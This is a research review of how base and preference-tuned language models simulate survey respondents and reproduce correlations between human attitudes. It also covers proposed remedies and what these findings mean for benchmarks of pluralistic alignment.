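Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and preference-tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave each model the history of a game and correlated its predicted probabilities with the players' next choices. Base models did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Giving both versions the same plain-text prompt reduced the base models' advantage to five wins for every loss, so prompt format explains only part of that advantage.

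The result reversed when there was no history to use. Tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in the bargaining games, tuned models won 61 to 32 in the first round and lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that tuning teaches models how people should behave, and that people in simple one-off decisions behave roughly as theory recommends. In one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In repeated games, people also retaliate, bluff and build reputations.

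This explanation is plausible, but the reversal could also mean that tuned models make less use of information from earlier rounds about a particular player. That possibility matters more for questionnaires. A questionnaire in one prompt resembles the later rounds, because each new answer should take account of the respondent's earlier answers, whereas a single question in a fresh request resembles a one-shot game.

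Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested this use of earlier information on surveys and other tasks where people differ. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in 7. But on eight tests of general ability, it improved accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 2. The harm was therefore specific to tasks in which the model has to adapt to new information about a person or a distribution.

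In one task, the models read up to 21 of a participant's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. The last three columns below convert the reported losses into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gave to the person's real answer.

| | Correct best guesses, base | Correct best guesses, tuned | Probability of real answer, base | Probability of real answer, tuned | Probability of real answer, Spectrum Tuning |
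|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 22% | 2% | 26% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 18% | 1% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 21% | 17% | 24% |

The tuned models' top predictions were nearly as accurate as the base models'. The large loss for Gemma and Qwen came from overconfidence: when their top prediction was wrong, they gave almost no probability to the real answer. This looks much more like sharpening of the predictions than a change in the information about people in the models, although some of the missing probability may have gone to text that was not an answer option. If a researcher generates questionnaire responses by sampling from such confident predictions, later answers will probably follow earlier ones too rigidly.

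The remedy in the last column starts from the base model. Sorensen and colleagues assembled tasks from more than 40 data sources, many of them consisting of one person's answers in random order. They trained base models on some of these tasks, rewarding them for giving high probability to each answer that followed, and kept other data sources for testing. On the test tasks with multiple-choice answers, the resulting models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Training after the base stage therefore need not destroy a model's ability to represent how uncertain an answer is, and its effect depends on the training objective.

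Even this task measures structure only indirectly, because a model can predict many survey answers from national frequencies without using the person's earlier answers. To isolate the connections between opinions, a researcher could replace those earlier answers with someone else's and measure how much worse the predictions get. Doing this for each training stage would take little compute.

### Simulated individuals and correlations between questions

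*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compares five pairs of small open models. Most pairs consist of an instruction-tuned model and a preference-tuned one. The Tulu-2 and Tulu-2-DPO pair is particularly useful because it isolates the DPO stage.

In one experiment, Murthy and colleagues had 150 simulated people name the colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice. Among real people, two answers from the same person are more alike than answers from different people, which is a sign of stable individual differences. No model came near human diversity on this and a second task, and the preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than their counterparts without preference tuning. This matters for the structure of attitudes because if a persona's repeated answers differ as much as answers from two different personas, it has no stable opinion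 that could correlate with another. But the study measures only variation in answers to the same question, not correlations between questions.

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, measured those correlations before and after DPO. They simulated the answers of 277 professional philosophers to 100 questions, on topics from the existence of God to capital punishment. Each profile gave the philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. As in the studies of other populations, the models relied too heavily on the profile. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but the average gap in the simulations was 69 points.

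Shi and Haupt tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 3,434 examples from an earlier survey. Each example paired a philosopher's real position, as the preferred reply, with the opposite position.

| | Philosophers | Llama before DPO | Llama after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance of answers to a question | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| Variance captured by the six main dimensions | 22.4% | 30.0% | 33.5% |
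| Distance from the human distribution of correlations | 0 | 0.155 | 0.062 |
| Agreement with the human pattern of correlations | 1 | 0.064 | 0.083 |

Shi and Haupt conclude that DPO preserves the correlations better but reduces diversity. The evidence for better preservation is weak. The distance in the third row compares how many correlations are weak, moderate or strong, but not which questions they connect, so shuffling the names of the questions would not change it. Agreement on which questions are correlated started very low and hardly improved. The six main dimensions captured even more of the variance, which moved the model further from the philosophers.

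The human correlations are also uncertain, because the philosophers answered only 19 per cent of the questions on average. If they skipped questions at random, a typical pair of questions would have about ten respondents in common, and a correlation from ten people has a standard error of around 0.33. Some of the human distribution that the model came to match may therefore be noise, and a second sample of philosophers might also show low agreement with the first.

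The loss of diversity is clearer. After DPO, the model gave all philosophers the same answer on 15 questions. Preference collapse may explain this. If most philosophers accept a position and the model makes little use of their profiles, training with a small β pushes it to answer "accept" for everyone. Shi and Haupt used a β of 0.1. They also mention overfitting and the small number of examples as possible causes, and their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

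It is unclear how far the result applies to commercial preference tuning, which rewards replies that raters find helpful, polite or safe, whereas the examples here contained the philosophers' own views. Shi and Haupt call the model before DPO "base", but about 94 per cent of its answers were valid and in the required format, which suggests that it had already learned to follow instructions. The experiment therefore compares one small model before and after an added DPO stage.

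### Why base models are hard to compare

Base models follow persona instructions less reliably than tuned ones. Suh and colleagues tested this by changing the education level in the prompt. People's opinions differ more when their education levels are further apart. The base Llama-2-7B model's predictions did not show this pattern, so the model was hardly using the education label. After training on survey data, it reproduced the pattern, even for education levels absent from the training data.

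The wording of the persona can matter as much as the model. For the base version of Llama-3-70B, the error was 0.138 when the prompt presented the group as the answer to an earlier survey question. It was 0.209 when the prompt told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, which is worse than giving every option the same probability. A base model continues text, so a partly completed questionnaire suits it better than an instruction. Shapira and colleagues had a similar problem with answer format. When they replaced a structured ending with a looser one, the base models' probability of giving any valid answer fell from about 90 per cent to less than 10.

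This confound is more serious for structure than for averages. If researchers send each question in a separate request, a base model that doesn't use the profile will produce uncorrelated answers, even if it has learned which opinions go together. If tuning then teaches it to use the profile, correlations will appear. A researcher who compared only the two correlation tables might conclude that preference tuning had made the simulated respondents' opinions ideological, when supervised fine-tuning had only taught the model to use the profile.

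Silicon sampling studies of earlier and later models also differ in more than tuning. GPT-3's associations were slightly too weak, while those of many later, tuned models were much too strong. But GPT-3 was given eleven of each person's real answers, and the later models were mostly given only short profiles, which could account for much of the change.

Excluding base models that fail to follow the format only partly solves the problem. Shapira and colleagues dropped any pair in which either model assigned less than 80 per cent of its probability to valid answers. This makes the remaining comparisons fairer, but the conclusions then apply only to base models that can handle the task. Researchers using personas would also need to check whether the base model responds to the persona at all, because a model can give valid answers that are unrelated to it.

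### The experiment that is still needed

Few studies have directly tested covariance across training stages, and Shi and Haupt's covers only one added stage. A better experiment would give the same personas, questions and prompts to the base, supervised and preference-tuned versions of one model. Murthy and colleagues list two suitable models, Tulu-2 and Tulu-2-DPO, which both derive from Llama-2-7B, so the three form a complete series. The OLMo 2 family is newer and larger, and SimBench includes both the base and DPO versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

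Each persona should match a real participant in a survey that includes several established scales, so that the researcher can fit the same factor model to the human answers and to the model's answers at each training stage. The researcher should sample answers at the same temperature at every stage, because asking a model to state percentages doesn't produce individual respondents. The model at each stage should receive the prompt both as plain text and in chat format. If the result changes with the format, the experiment is measuring something other than the effect of training.

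At each training stage, the researcher would test configural, metric, scalar and strict invariance against the human data, then compare factor variances and covariances within and between groups. Fitting the factor model to two successive stages at once would show which parameters change between them. The researcher could use the arithmetic of rewards and sharpening to decide which changes to look for.

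| What a training stage mainly does | Expected change in the answers |
|---|---|
| Rewards the same answers for every persona | Intercepts or thresholds shift, while loadings on the log-odds scale stay the same |
| Sharpens all distributions | Loadings or factor variances rise, and personas with the same profile differ less |
| Teaches the model to use the profile | Group averages move apart, with little change among personas that share a profile |
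| Makes later answers depend more on earlier ones | Correlations within a profile rise, but only when questions share a prompt |

Real tuning may do several of these at once, so the experiment needs controls that separate them. To test for sharpening, the researcher can lower the base model's temperature until its answers are as concentrated as the tuned model's. If the factor correlations then match, sharpening probably explains most of tuning's effect on the structure. If the tuned model's correlations are still higher, sharpening alone does not explain the difference.

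To check whether a model uses its persona, the researcher can swap profiles between respondents and measure how much the answers change at each training stage. If the base model's answers barely change, its prompt can include some of the respondent's real answers to other questions, presented as an unfinished questionnaire. Models from later stages must then receive the same answers. This makes the task easier, but it also tests whether the base model can reproduce the relationships between opinions when the prompt makes clear whom it should simulate.

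The tuned model may give the same answer for every persona on some questions, as Llama did for the philosophers, so the factor models should use the same set of questions at every stage. A second human sample would again serve as the benchmark. The experiment would also need several model families, because each developer's raters and training examples in effect define a different reward.

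## Attempts to restore the missing structure

Most proposed remedies for distorted persona samples either make the answers more varied or give the model more information about each person. Comparing them helps locate the fault, because a remedy that works shows what the personas lacked. How much a successful remedy proves about the language model depends on the human data the remedy used.

### Why added randomness is a false remedy

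The easiest way to weaken correlations that are too strong is to make the answers more random, for instance by raising the temperature. Suppose the personas' expected answers to two questions correlate at 0.6, while real people's answers correlate at 0.2. Random variation lowers the personas' correlation, as measurement error does in a human survey. When it makes up two thirds of the variance in the answers to each question, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the mismatch seems to have gone.

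It reappears when the same personas answer twice. If each persona's two answers are independent draws, their correlation across personas, known as *test-retest reliability*, equals

variance of expected answers between personas ÷ total variance of answers.

In the example this is one third. Real people answer much more consistently. In the American study of newspaper opinion pieces, answers given ten days apart correlated at 0.65 to 0.75, depending on how partisan the respondents were. Genuine changes of mind lower these correlations, so they understate how reliably people answer.

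Adding randomness also fails to correct the pattern. In the earlier example, personas raise the correlation between two tax questions from 0.50 to 0.75, and the correlation between tax and abortion from 0.10 to 0.30. Enough randomness to bring the tax and abortion correlation back to 0.10 also cuts the correlation between the tax questions to 0.25, half the human value.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, which found that personas follow the party line too closely, measured this trade-off on the opinion-piece study. It tested higher temperatures, instructions to avoid party stereotypes, and several kinds of life story. With Qwen3.8-27B, these personas were only 33 to 59 per cent as reliable as people. They switched sides on an issue between two askings in 15 to 18 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for people, so a simulated panel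 would show about twice the real amount of opinion change.

Some of that shortfall exists without the remedies, since Qwen's plain demographic personas reached only 52 per cent. The problem also varies by model. Raising the temperature hardly changed the reliability of Gemma's personas, which stayed near the human level. GPT-6.1-Sol's personas were more reliable than people.

Making the answers consistent again reveals more of the original mismatch with human correlations. Bang, Kim and Min concentrated each Qwen persona's probabilities on its most likely answers until its reliability was near the human level. The distance between the synthetic and human correlation tables rose from 1.46–1.87 to 2.24–2.54. For another human sample, the distance was 1.10.

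### Differences that last

If noise is the wrong kind of variety, personas need to differ in ways that persist across questions and occasions. Bang, Kim and Min write these differences into the prompt. Their Latent-Predisposition Personas start from the usual demographic and partisan profile and then go through five steps.

1. *Engagement.* Each persona follows politics closely (25 per cent), somewhat (35 per cent) or rarely (40 per cent).
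2. *Value priorities.* Six values, such as tradition, security and achievement, are each "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to the persona, at random.
3. *Deviations from the party line.* For each issue, a random draw decides whether the persona is more liberal or more conservative than people who share its general politics. Highly engaged personas have no stated deviations. Moderately engaged ones agree with their side on 48 per cent of issues, and the least engaged on only 19 per cent.
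4. *Sharpening.* A program raises the model's answer probabilities to the power 1/0.15, which turns a 60–40 split into about 94–6.
5. *Calibration.* The program shifts the answers to each question until their totals match published survey totals, usually within each party, while keeping the personas in the same order from low to high.

One printed persona is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is "noticeably more liberal" than his own side on regulating Wall Street and "noticeably more conservative" on taxes. The third step follows Converse's account of citizens who pay little attention to politics.

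The table compares correlation errors at 90 per cent of human reliability, so that no method gains from noise. The best alternative is the one with the lowest error among those of six other persona types that could reach that reliability. The last column gives the percentage of the gap between that alternative and a second human sample that the new method closes.

| Survey and model | Second human sample | Latent-Predisposition Personas | Best alternative | Share of gap closed |
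|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion-piece study, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 48% |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 39% |
| Spending study, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 32% |
| Opinion-piece study, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 | 43% |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 66% |
| Spending study, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 18% |

The method has the lowest error in all six rows, though its lead in the last row is uncertain and held in only 76 per cent of resamples. Its error is still well above that of a second human sample in every row. The General Social Survey and spending results are more convincing than the opinion-piece results, because the researchers chose the method's settings using half of the opinion-piece respondents, partly by how well the correlations fitted.

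The method worked only partly on GPT-6.1-Sol. It reduced the error from 3.91 to 2.47 with national totals alone, but with totals for each party its error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for the best alternative. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each stated deviation to every question on that issue, so its answers to questions on the same subject correlated about twice as strongly as people's answers do. The method also only partly corrected the personas' overreaction to messages. News-style frames moved real people's opinions on the topic by 0.10 standard deviations, those of Qwen's plain personas by 0.64, and those of its new personas by 0.39.

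The control experiments show more about what personas lack than the main comparison does. In the opinion-piece study, adding hobbies and daily routines instead of the political traits left Qwen's error at 2.10, so a longer prompt is not enough. Removing the deviations raised the error from 1.68 to 1.85 for Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 for Gemma. Removing the values raised it for Qwen but lowered it for Gemma.

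This is to be expected, because the deviations are drawn independently for each issue. They weaken correlations across issues as noise does, except that they persist when the questions are asked again. They give the model no new information about which opinions belong together. Only the values could supply a shared, non-partisan reason for two opinions to align, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

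In another control, the researchers left the traits out of the prompt and shifted the plain personas' answer probabilities arithmetically. At human-level reliability, this recovered most of the gain for Qwen (an error of 1.74, against 1.65 for the full method and 2.51 for plain personas) but almost none for Gemma. Qwen's personas apparently needed only some lasting individual difference, whereas Gemma's also required the model to infer what that difference implied for each question. Neither result suggests that the models already represent the missing people and only need a better instruction to produce them. When the prompt stated deviations on only three issues, Qwen's opinions on the other two remained as closely related to the rest as before.

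### Learning which answers occur together

A model can also learn lasting differences between people from real questionnaires. Huang and colleagues' single-question models lost nearly all of a scale's internal consistency. Their FR-LLM method combines two fine-tuned models. The first learns from single answers how often people with a given background choose each option. The second learns from complete questionnaires, with the questions in random order, to predict each answer from the ones before it. The first is good at marginal distributions and the second at relationships between answers.

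To join them, the second model writes 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person. A program pools these within population groups and gives each questionnaire a weight, so that the weighted totals match the first model's marginal distributions. Many sets of weights could do this. If P(y) is the original share of questionnaires with the answers y, the program chooses the new distribution Q that satisfies the totals and has the smallest value of

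Σ Q(y) × log[Q(y) / P(y)].

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when Q equals P and grows as they move apart. The solution has the form

Q(y) = P(y) × w₁(y₁) × w₂(y₂) × …,

with one weight for each answer to each question. The program then samples whole questionnaires and never edits an individual answer.

Suppose that, of 100 candidate questionnaires, 40 have yes answers to both of two questions, 40 have no answers to both, and 10 have each mixed combination. Half the answers to each question are then yes. If the first model estimates that the correct share is 70 per cent for both questions, the weighted numbers become about 61 for two yeses, 21 for two noes and 9 for each mixed combination. The odds ratio between the questions is still 16, and the correlation falls only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57.

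Huang and colleagues tested the method on a 21-question scale of human values from the European Social Survey and a 12-question scale of teachers' confidence, using two small models. They held out some sub-scales, some countries, or both. In all 12 comparisons, FR-LLM came closest to the human data on internal consistency and on the combinations of answers within a sub-scale. It usually matched human answers to single questions about as well as the single-question model did.

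The method still falls short of the human-to-human benchmark. On unseen sub-scales of the values questionnaire, Qwen's average error in Cronbach's alpha was 0.078, compared with 0.363 for the single-question model and 0.007 between two resamples of the human respondents. The whole method closed 86 per cent of the gap between an untrained model and those resamples. Nearly all of that improvement came from the second model, which had an error of 0.076 before the weighting. The weighting brought the marginal distributions and the combinations of answers closer to the human ones but did not improve internal consistency.

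These measures compare questions within one sub-scale, so they do not test whether the method reproduces the weaker relationships between sub-scales, where prompted personas do worst. The method does not need a large training set, however. When trained on 1,000 complete questionnaires, it had an error in alpha of 0.066 on a test of 1,000 people.

### Interviews and long self-reports

Researchers can take individual differences directly from real people. When they ask the model each question separately, a fuller description of each person also recovers some of the covariance between answers that a short profile leaves out.

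*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, following an existing protocol that runs from childhood to views on current issues. They also answered the General Social Survey and other questionnaires, and repeated them two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each person from demographics, a paragraph the person had written, survey answers, the interview, or the survey and interview together. The researchers withheld the person's survey answer to the question being predicted and dropped questions that largely repeated an interview question, but an interview could still contain the answer.

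| General Social Survey questions | Demographics | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variance captured by the main dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |

The fuller descriptions removed about 60 per cent of the excess in each of the first three rows, without any attempt to adjust the correlations. This is the best evidence that prompted personas are over-constrained largely because their prompts contain too little information about the person. The correlations were still 1.75 times as strong as the human ones.

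Simulations based on short self-written paragraphs gave the weakest correlations of all, but they matched the human pattern of correlations less closely than simulations based on interviews or surveys. They were also the least accurate about individuals. Park and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to noise.

Simulations based on both the interview and the survey were also more accurate. They gave the person's exact answer 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for simulations based on demographics and 59.3 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. Participants themselves repeated their answers 79.5 per cent of the time two weeks later. A random fifth of the interview gave most of the benefit of the whole. In games played for real money, however, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did, whichever description they used.

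### When a richer persona adds little

Ahn, Mao and Lee reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026). They subtracted the average human answer to each question from every answer, so that predicting which statements are popular would not improve a model's score. This left each person's deviation from the average on each question. In a panel of 2,058 Americans who answered 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61 per cent of the variance in these deviations was stable. A general tendency to give higher or lower answers accounted for only 6 of those 61 points, and the other 55 were specific to the question.

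When given the person's earlier survey record, GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. The person's earlier answers to the same questions, which the model had not seen, recovered 58 per cent. The missing variety is therefore mostly real and stable, and random variation cannot replace it.

The two studies' results are compatible, because a profile helps when it contains something related to the question. Ahn and colleagues found that recovery depended heavily on the subject. The model recovered 13.4 of 55.7 available percentage points on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4 of 49.7 on 29 questions from other tasks. An interview about a person's life and views bears on many General Social Survey questions. Park and colleagues estimate that it contains the answer to about one in ten of them and grounds for inferring the answer to another four in ten.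 Such an interview is much less relevant to how someone plays a trust game.

Some of the loss comes from how the language model uses the survey records. A regression on the same records explained 15.4 per cent of the variance in the deviations, compared with 5.3 per cent for the language model. The regression had the advantage of having learned from other people's answers to the target question, but its result shows that the records contained more information about the deviations than the language model used.

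Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied without making them closer to those of the individuals it simulates. In a second dataset, Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers. The spread of its answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points. Judged by spread alone, the model would have seemed to improve. Park and colleagues had better results when they fine-tuned a model on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. Its accuracy was 75.2 per cent with interviews and surveys, but only 62.2 per cent with demographics.

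### Earlier answers and matched respondents

Survey answers cost less than interviews, and many panels already have them. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave each persona a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had it complete another. They did this for 139 pairs of questionnaires, with 40 people per pair. For all three models, the correlations between real scores on the first questionnaire and simulated scores on the second agreed with the human correlations at 0.70 to 0.73.

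That is good evidence about the pattern, because the prompt contained nothing about how the two questionnaires relate. The models reproduced the strength of the correlations much less accurately. In the largest group of pairs, the human correlations had a standard deviation of 0.15, and the average error was between 0.19 and 0.30, partly because the samples were small. Higher temperatures made the errors larger in every model. The direction of inference also mattered, although in a human population the correlation between two traits is the same in both directions. With Qwen, the correlation between empathy and conscientiousness was 0.63 when the persona started from empathy and −0.41 when it started from conscientiousness.

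Similar information helped moderately in Taiwan. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three open models a voter's demographics and 28 answers from a 2024 election survey, and asked them to predict 14 others. The best model was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for both a regression on demographics and always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a statistical method trained on other voters' answers to the 14 target questions, reached 58 per cent. On independence or unification with China, the country's main political division, the language models averaged 23 per cent, even though the prompt included three related answers. The random forest reached 56 per cent on that question.

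Another method borrows a whole respondent from a past survey. In *Matching-LLM*, Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024) paired each person in the World Values Survey with someone from the previous wave of similar age, sex, education, marital status, occupation and income. They then averaged the matched person's answer with GPT-4o's, giving the matched person's answer a weight of 0.23 in the United States and 0.31 in China. The borrowed answers for each respondent all come from one real person, so the correlations between them are real.

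In the United States, the average error in the correlations was 0.178 for the historical answers alone and 0.141 when they were combined with GPT-4o's. In China it was 0.084 and 0.085, so adding GPT-4o's answers did not reduce the error. This method can also produce accurate correlations from answers that vary too little. GPT-4o gave the same answer for every American on whether theft and bribery are justifiable, so the combined answers to those two questions are the historical answers scaled down, plus a constant. They correlate with each other exactly as the historical answers do, but have only 23 per cent of the spread.

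### Generated life stories

In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) try to get individuality from the model itself. They prompt a base model with "Tell me about yourself" and collect about 10,000 life stories. They use a base model because, they say, instruction-tuned models write short, evasive stories. The model then answers demographic questions several times as each story's narrator, which gives a probability for each age group, level of education and so on. A matching procedure picks the story that best fits each real respondent, and the model answers the survey after reading that story, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the stories into long interviews, which a language model reviews for consistency.

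The gains in structure were small. On three Pew surveys, the distance between Llama-3-70B's correlation table and the human one was 1.07, 0.97 and 0.77 with life stories, against 1.11, 1.07 and 0.81 with a short biography built from demographic facts. Two halves of the human sample differed by 0.42, 0.41 and 0.33, so the stories closed between 5 and 15 per cent of the gap between the short-biography results and this human baseline. On the first survey, the other base model, Mixtral, came slightly closer to the human table with randomly assigned stories (0.81) than with matched ones (0.85 at best). A life story may be vivid but contain little information about the surveyed opinions, as was the case with the hobbies and routines in the control experiment with Qwen.

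### What the human data contribute

A method that starts from the correlations it is meant to reproduce cannot show that the language model had learned them. The Gaussian copula that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used as a baseline is the extreme case, since it reproduces human correlations without using any text.

| Method | Human data needed | Do the data contain correlations between the target questions? |
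|---|---|---|
| Generated life stories | Demographic profiles | No |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | Profiles with party and ideology, published totals, and one survey's individual answers to choose the settings | Only for that one survey |
| Earlier answers | Each person's answers to other questions | No |
| Interviews and surveys | A long self-report from everyone simulated | No, but the self-reports carry related ones |
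| FR-LLM | Complete questionnaires from other people | Not for unseen sub-scales; yes for known sub-scales in new countries |
| Matched respondents | The same questions in an earlier wave, and some current answers to set the weight | Yes, from the earlier wave |
| Gaussian copula | Complete answers to the target questions | Yes |

The results for earlier answers are therefore the most direct evidence that language models have learned which attitudes go together. FR-LLM's results on unseen sub-scales show that a model can extend a structure learned from people to new questions, which is useful but doesn't show that the model already had that structure. The results for matched respondents mainly show that attitudes change slowly.

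A researcher who only wants a correct estimate may not care where the structure came from. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, correct synthetic averages with a small human sample:

corrected average = average synthetic answer + average of (human answer − synthetic answer),

where the second average covers only the people who really answered. In the version that works best, a weight reduces the influence of the synthetic answers when they predict poorly. With 100 human answers, the typical bias over three survey questions fell from between 35 and 86 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent.

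The correction changes the estimated average, not the synthetic answers, so it doesn't show which opinions go together. Because a covariance is an average of products, the same method could in principle correct one, but only with data from people who had answered both questions. The synthetic data would then probably add little to those people's answers. Even for simple averages, Krsteski and colleagues found that estimates from 100 human answers plus synthetic ones were as precise as estimates from 101 to 107 human answers alone, or 114 in the best case.

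## What structural tests mean for evaluating pluralistic alignment

Researchers also use survey comparisons to judge whether an AI system represents people who disagree. The importance of response structure for this judgment depends on how the system must handle the disagreement.

### Three forms of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism in models. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time.) An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. A *steerably pluralistic* model can faithfully adopt a given perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value. A *distributionally pluralistic*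 model gives each answer to a prompt at the same rate as the target population.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton pluralistic answer would cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. A steerable model told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility would do so. If 50, 30 and 20 per cent of residents hold the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model would give those positions in the same proportions.

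For Overton pluralism on a single issue, a model has to cover the positions that people hold without inventing others. It does not need to reproduce the correct covariance between issues. When an answer covers several issues, the model also has to identify which combinations of views exist, though not exactly how common they are. For example, a summary of public opinion on taxes and abortion might describe only people who are liberal on both and people who are conservative on both. If the public divides equally on each issue and the underlying opinions correlate at 0.2, that summary leaves out 44 per cent of the public.

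For steerable pluralism, whether a model needs to reproduce the covariance between opinions depends on the instruction. A model told to argue as a utilitarian needs a consistent account of utilitarianism, and it can ignore how the opinions of actual utilitarians vary. But a system that knows a little about a user and infers the rest relies on that covariance. In the example of taxes and abortion, someone who is conservative on taxes has a 56 per cent chance of being conservative on abortion. A model that behaves as if the correlation were 0.6 would put the chance at 70 per cent, and an assistant built on it would stereotype its users. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes invite stereotyping, and they suggest testing combinations of attributes. Such tests help to check averages, but a model could have the right average for every combination and still overstate the correlation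 between opinions.

Distributional pluralism has the closest connection to structure. Sorensen and colleagues define it for a given prompt and don't limit a prompt to one question. If the prompt is a whole questionnaire, the model has to produce each combination of answers as often as the population does, so the definition requires correct structure. The usual tests put only one question in each prompt, and a model can pass them whatever the correlations between its answers.

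### Matching every question and representing nobody

Suppose 50 members of a group of 100 back a carbon tax and 50 back new nuclear power stations. The two policies may have the same supporters or different ones.

| | Same supporters | Opposite supporters | Unrelated opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back both policies | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Back only the carbon tax | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Back only nuclear power | 0 | 50 | 25 |
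| Back neither | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Correlation | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If half of a real group supports only one policy and the other half supports only a second, a model can get a perfect score on both questions by simulating half of its respondents as supporting both policies and half as supporting neither. None of these synthetic respondents would hold a combination of views that any real member holds. If the model instead simulated the two opinions as unrelated, half of its respondents would hold a combination that no real member holds.

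The difference matters to anyone who uses the data to make a decision. If a government adopts both policies and the same 50 people support both, those 50 get everything they wanted and the other 50 get nothing they wanted. If a different 50 people support each policy, everyone gets one policy they support and one they don't.

Wu and Bodhwani describe a related failure between groups. If two groups of equal size choose an option at rates of 80 and 20 per cent and a model reverses the rates, the total is still 50 per cent. Checking each group separately exposes that error but not the one in the table, which occurs within a single group.

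If shares *p* and *q* of a group back two policies, the share that backs both can range from the larger of 0 and *p* + *q* − 1 to the smaller of *p* and *q*. When 90 per cent back each policy, between 80 and 90 per cent must back both, so the marginal distributions nearly determine how many people hold each combination of views. When 50 per cent back each, anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent could back both. Question-by-question scores therefore reveal least about structure on the issues that divide people most, which are the issues that matter for pluralism. The problem also grows with the number of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, but the marginal distributions provide only ten numbers.

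### Benchmarks that score one question at a time

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) set a pattern that later work follows. The method connects a large language model to six smaller ones, each trained on news or social media from the left, centre or right. The paper evaluates all three forms of pluralism. For the Overton form, it measures the percentage of relevant values on a list that appear in the model's response to a situation. For the steerable form, one of its tests checks whether the model's most probable answer to a survey question matches the most common answer in a demographic group. For the distributional form, it compares the model's answer probabilities with a country's survey answers on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international polls. All these scores are averages over separate questions or situations.

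Newer studies use larger datasets but keep this approach. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on 28,763 country-question pairs, drawn from 2,088 questions and 131 countries. For each pair, a language model picks relevant attributes, such as religion or education, to add to age and gender. The method then forms groups from these attributes, writes several perspectives for each group and averages the predicted answers. It reduced the distance between predicted and real answers by 8 to 26 per cent compared with *Modular Pluralism*.

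That is good evidence that the method better predicts how a country divides on a single question. It can't support a claim about response structure, because the method generates new perspectives for each question, so no simulated person answers two. It is also weak evidence that the method represents the groups correctly. Giving all groups equal weight produced slightly more accurate totals than weighting them by estimated size. For one model, the distance was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with size weights. If the simulated groups and their estimated sizes were both right, weighting by size would be most accurate. The estimated sizes are rough, since they assume that attributes such as religion and education are unrelated, and Wu and colleagues found larger errors in the larger groups. A simulated population with the wrong composition can therefore do well on a benchmark that scores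 only the total.

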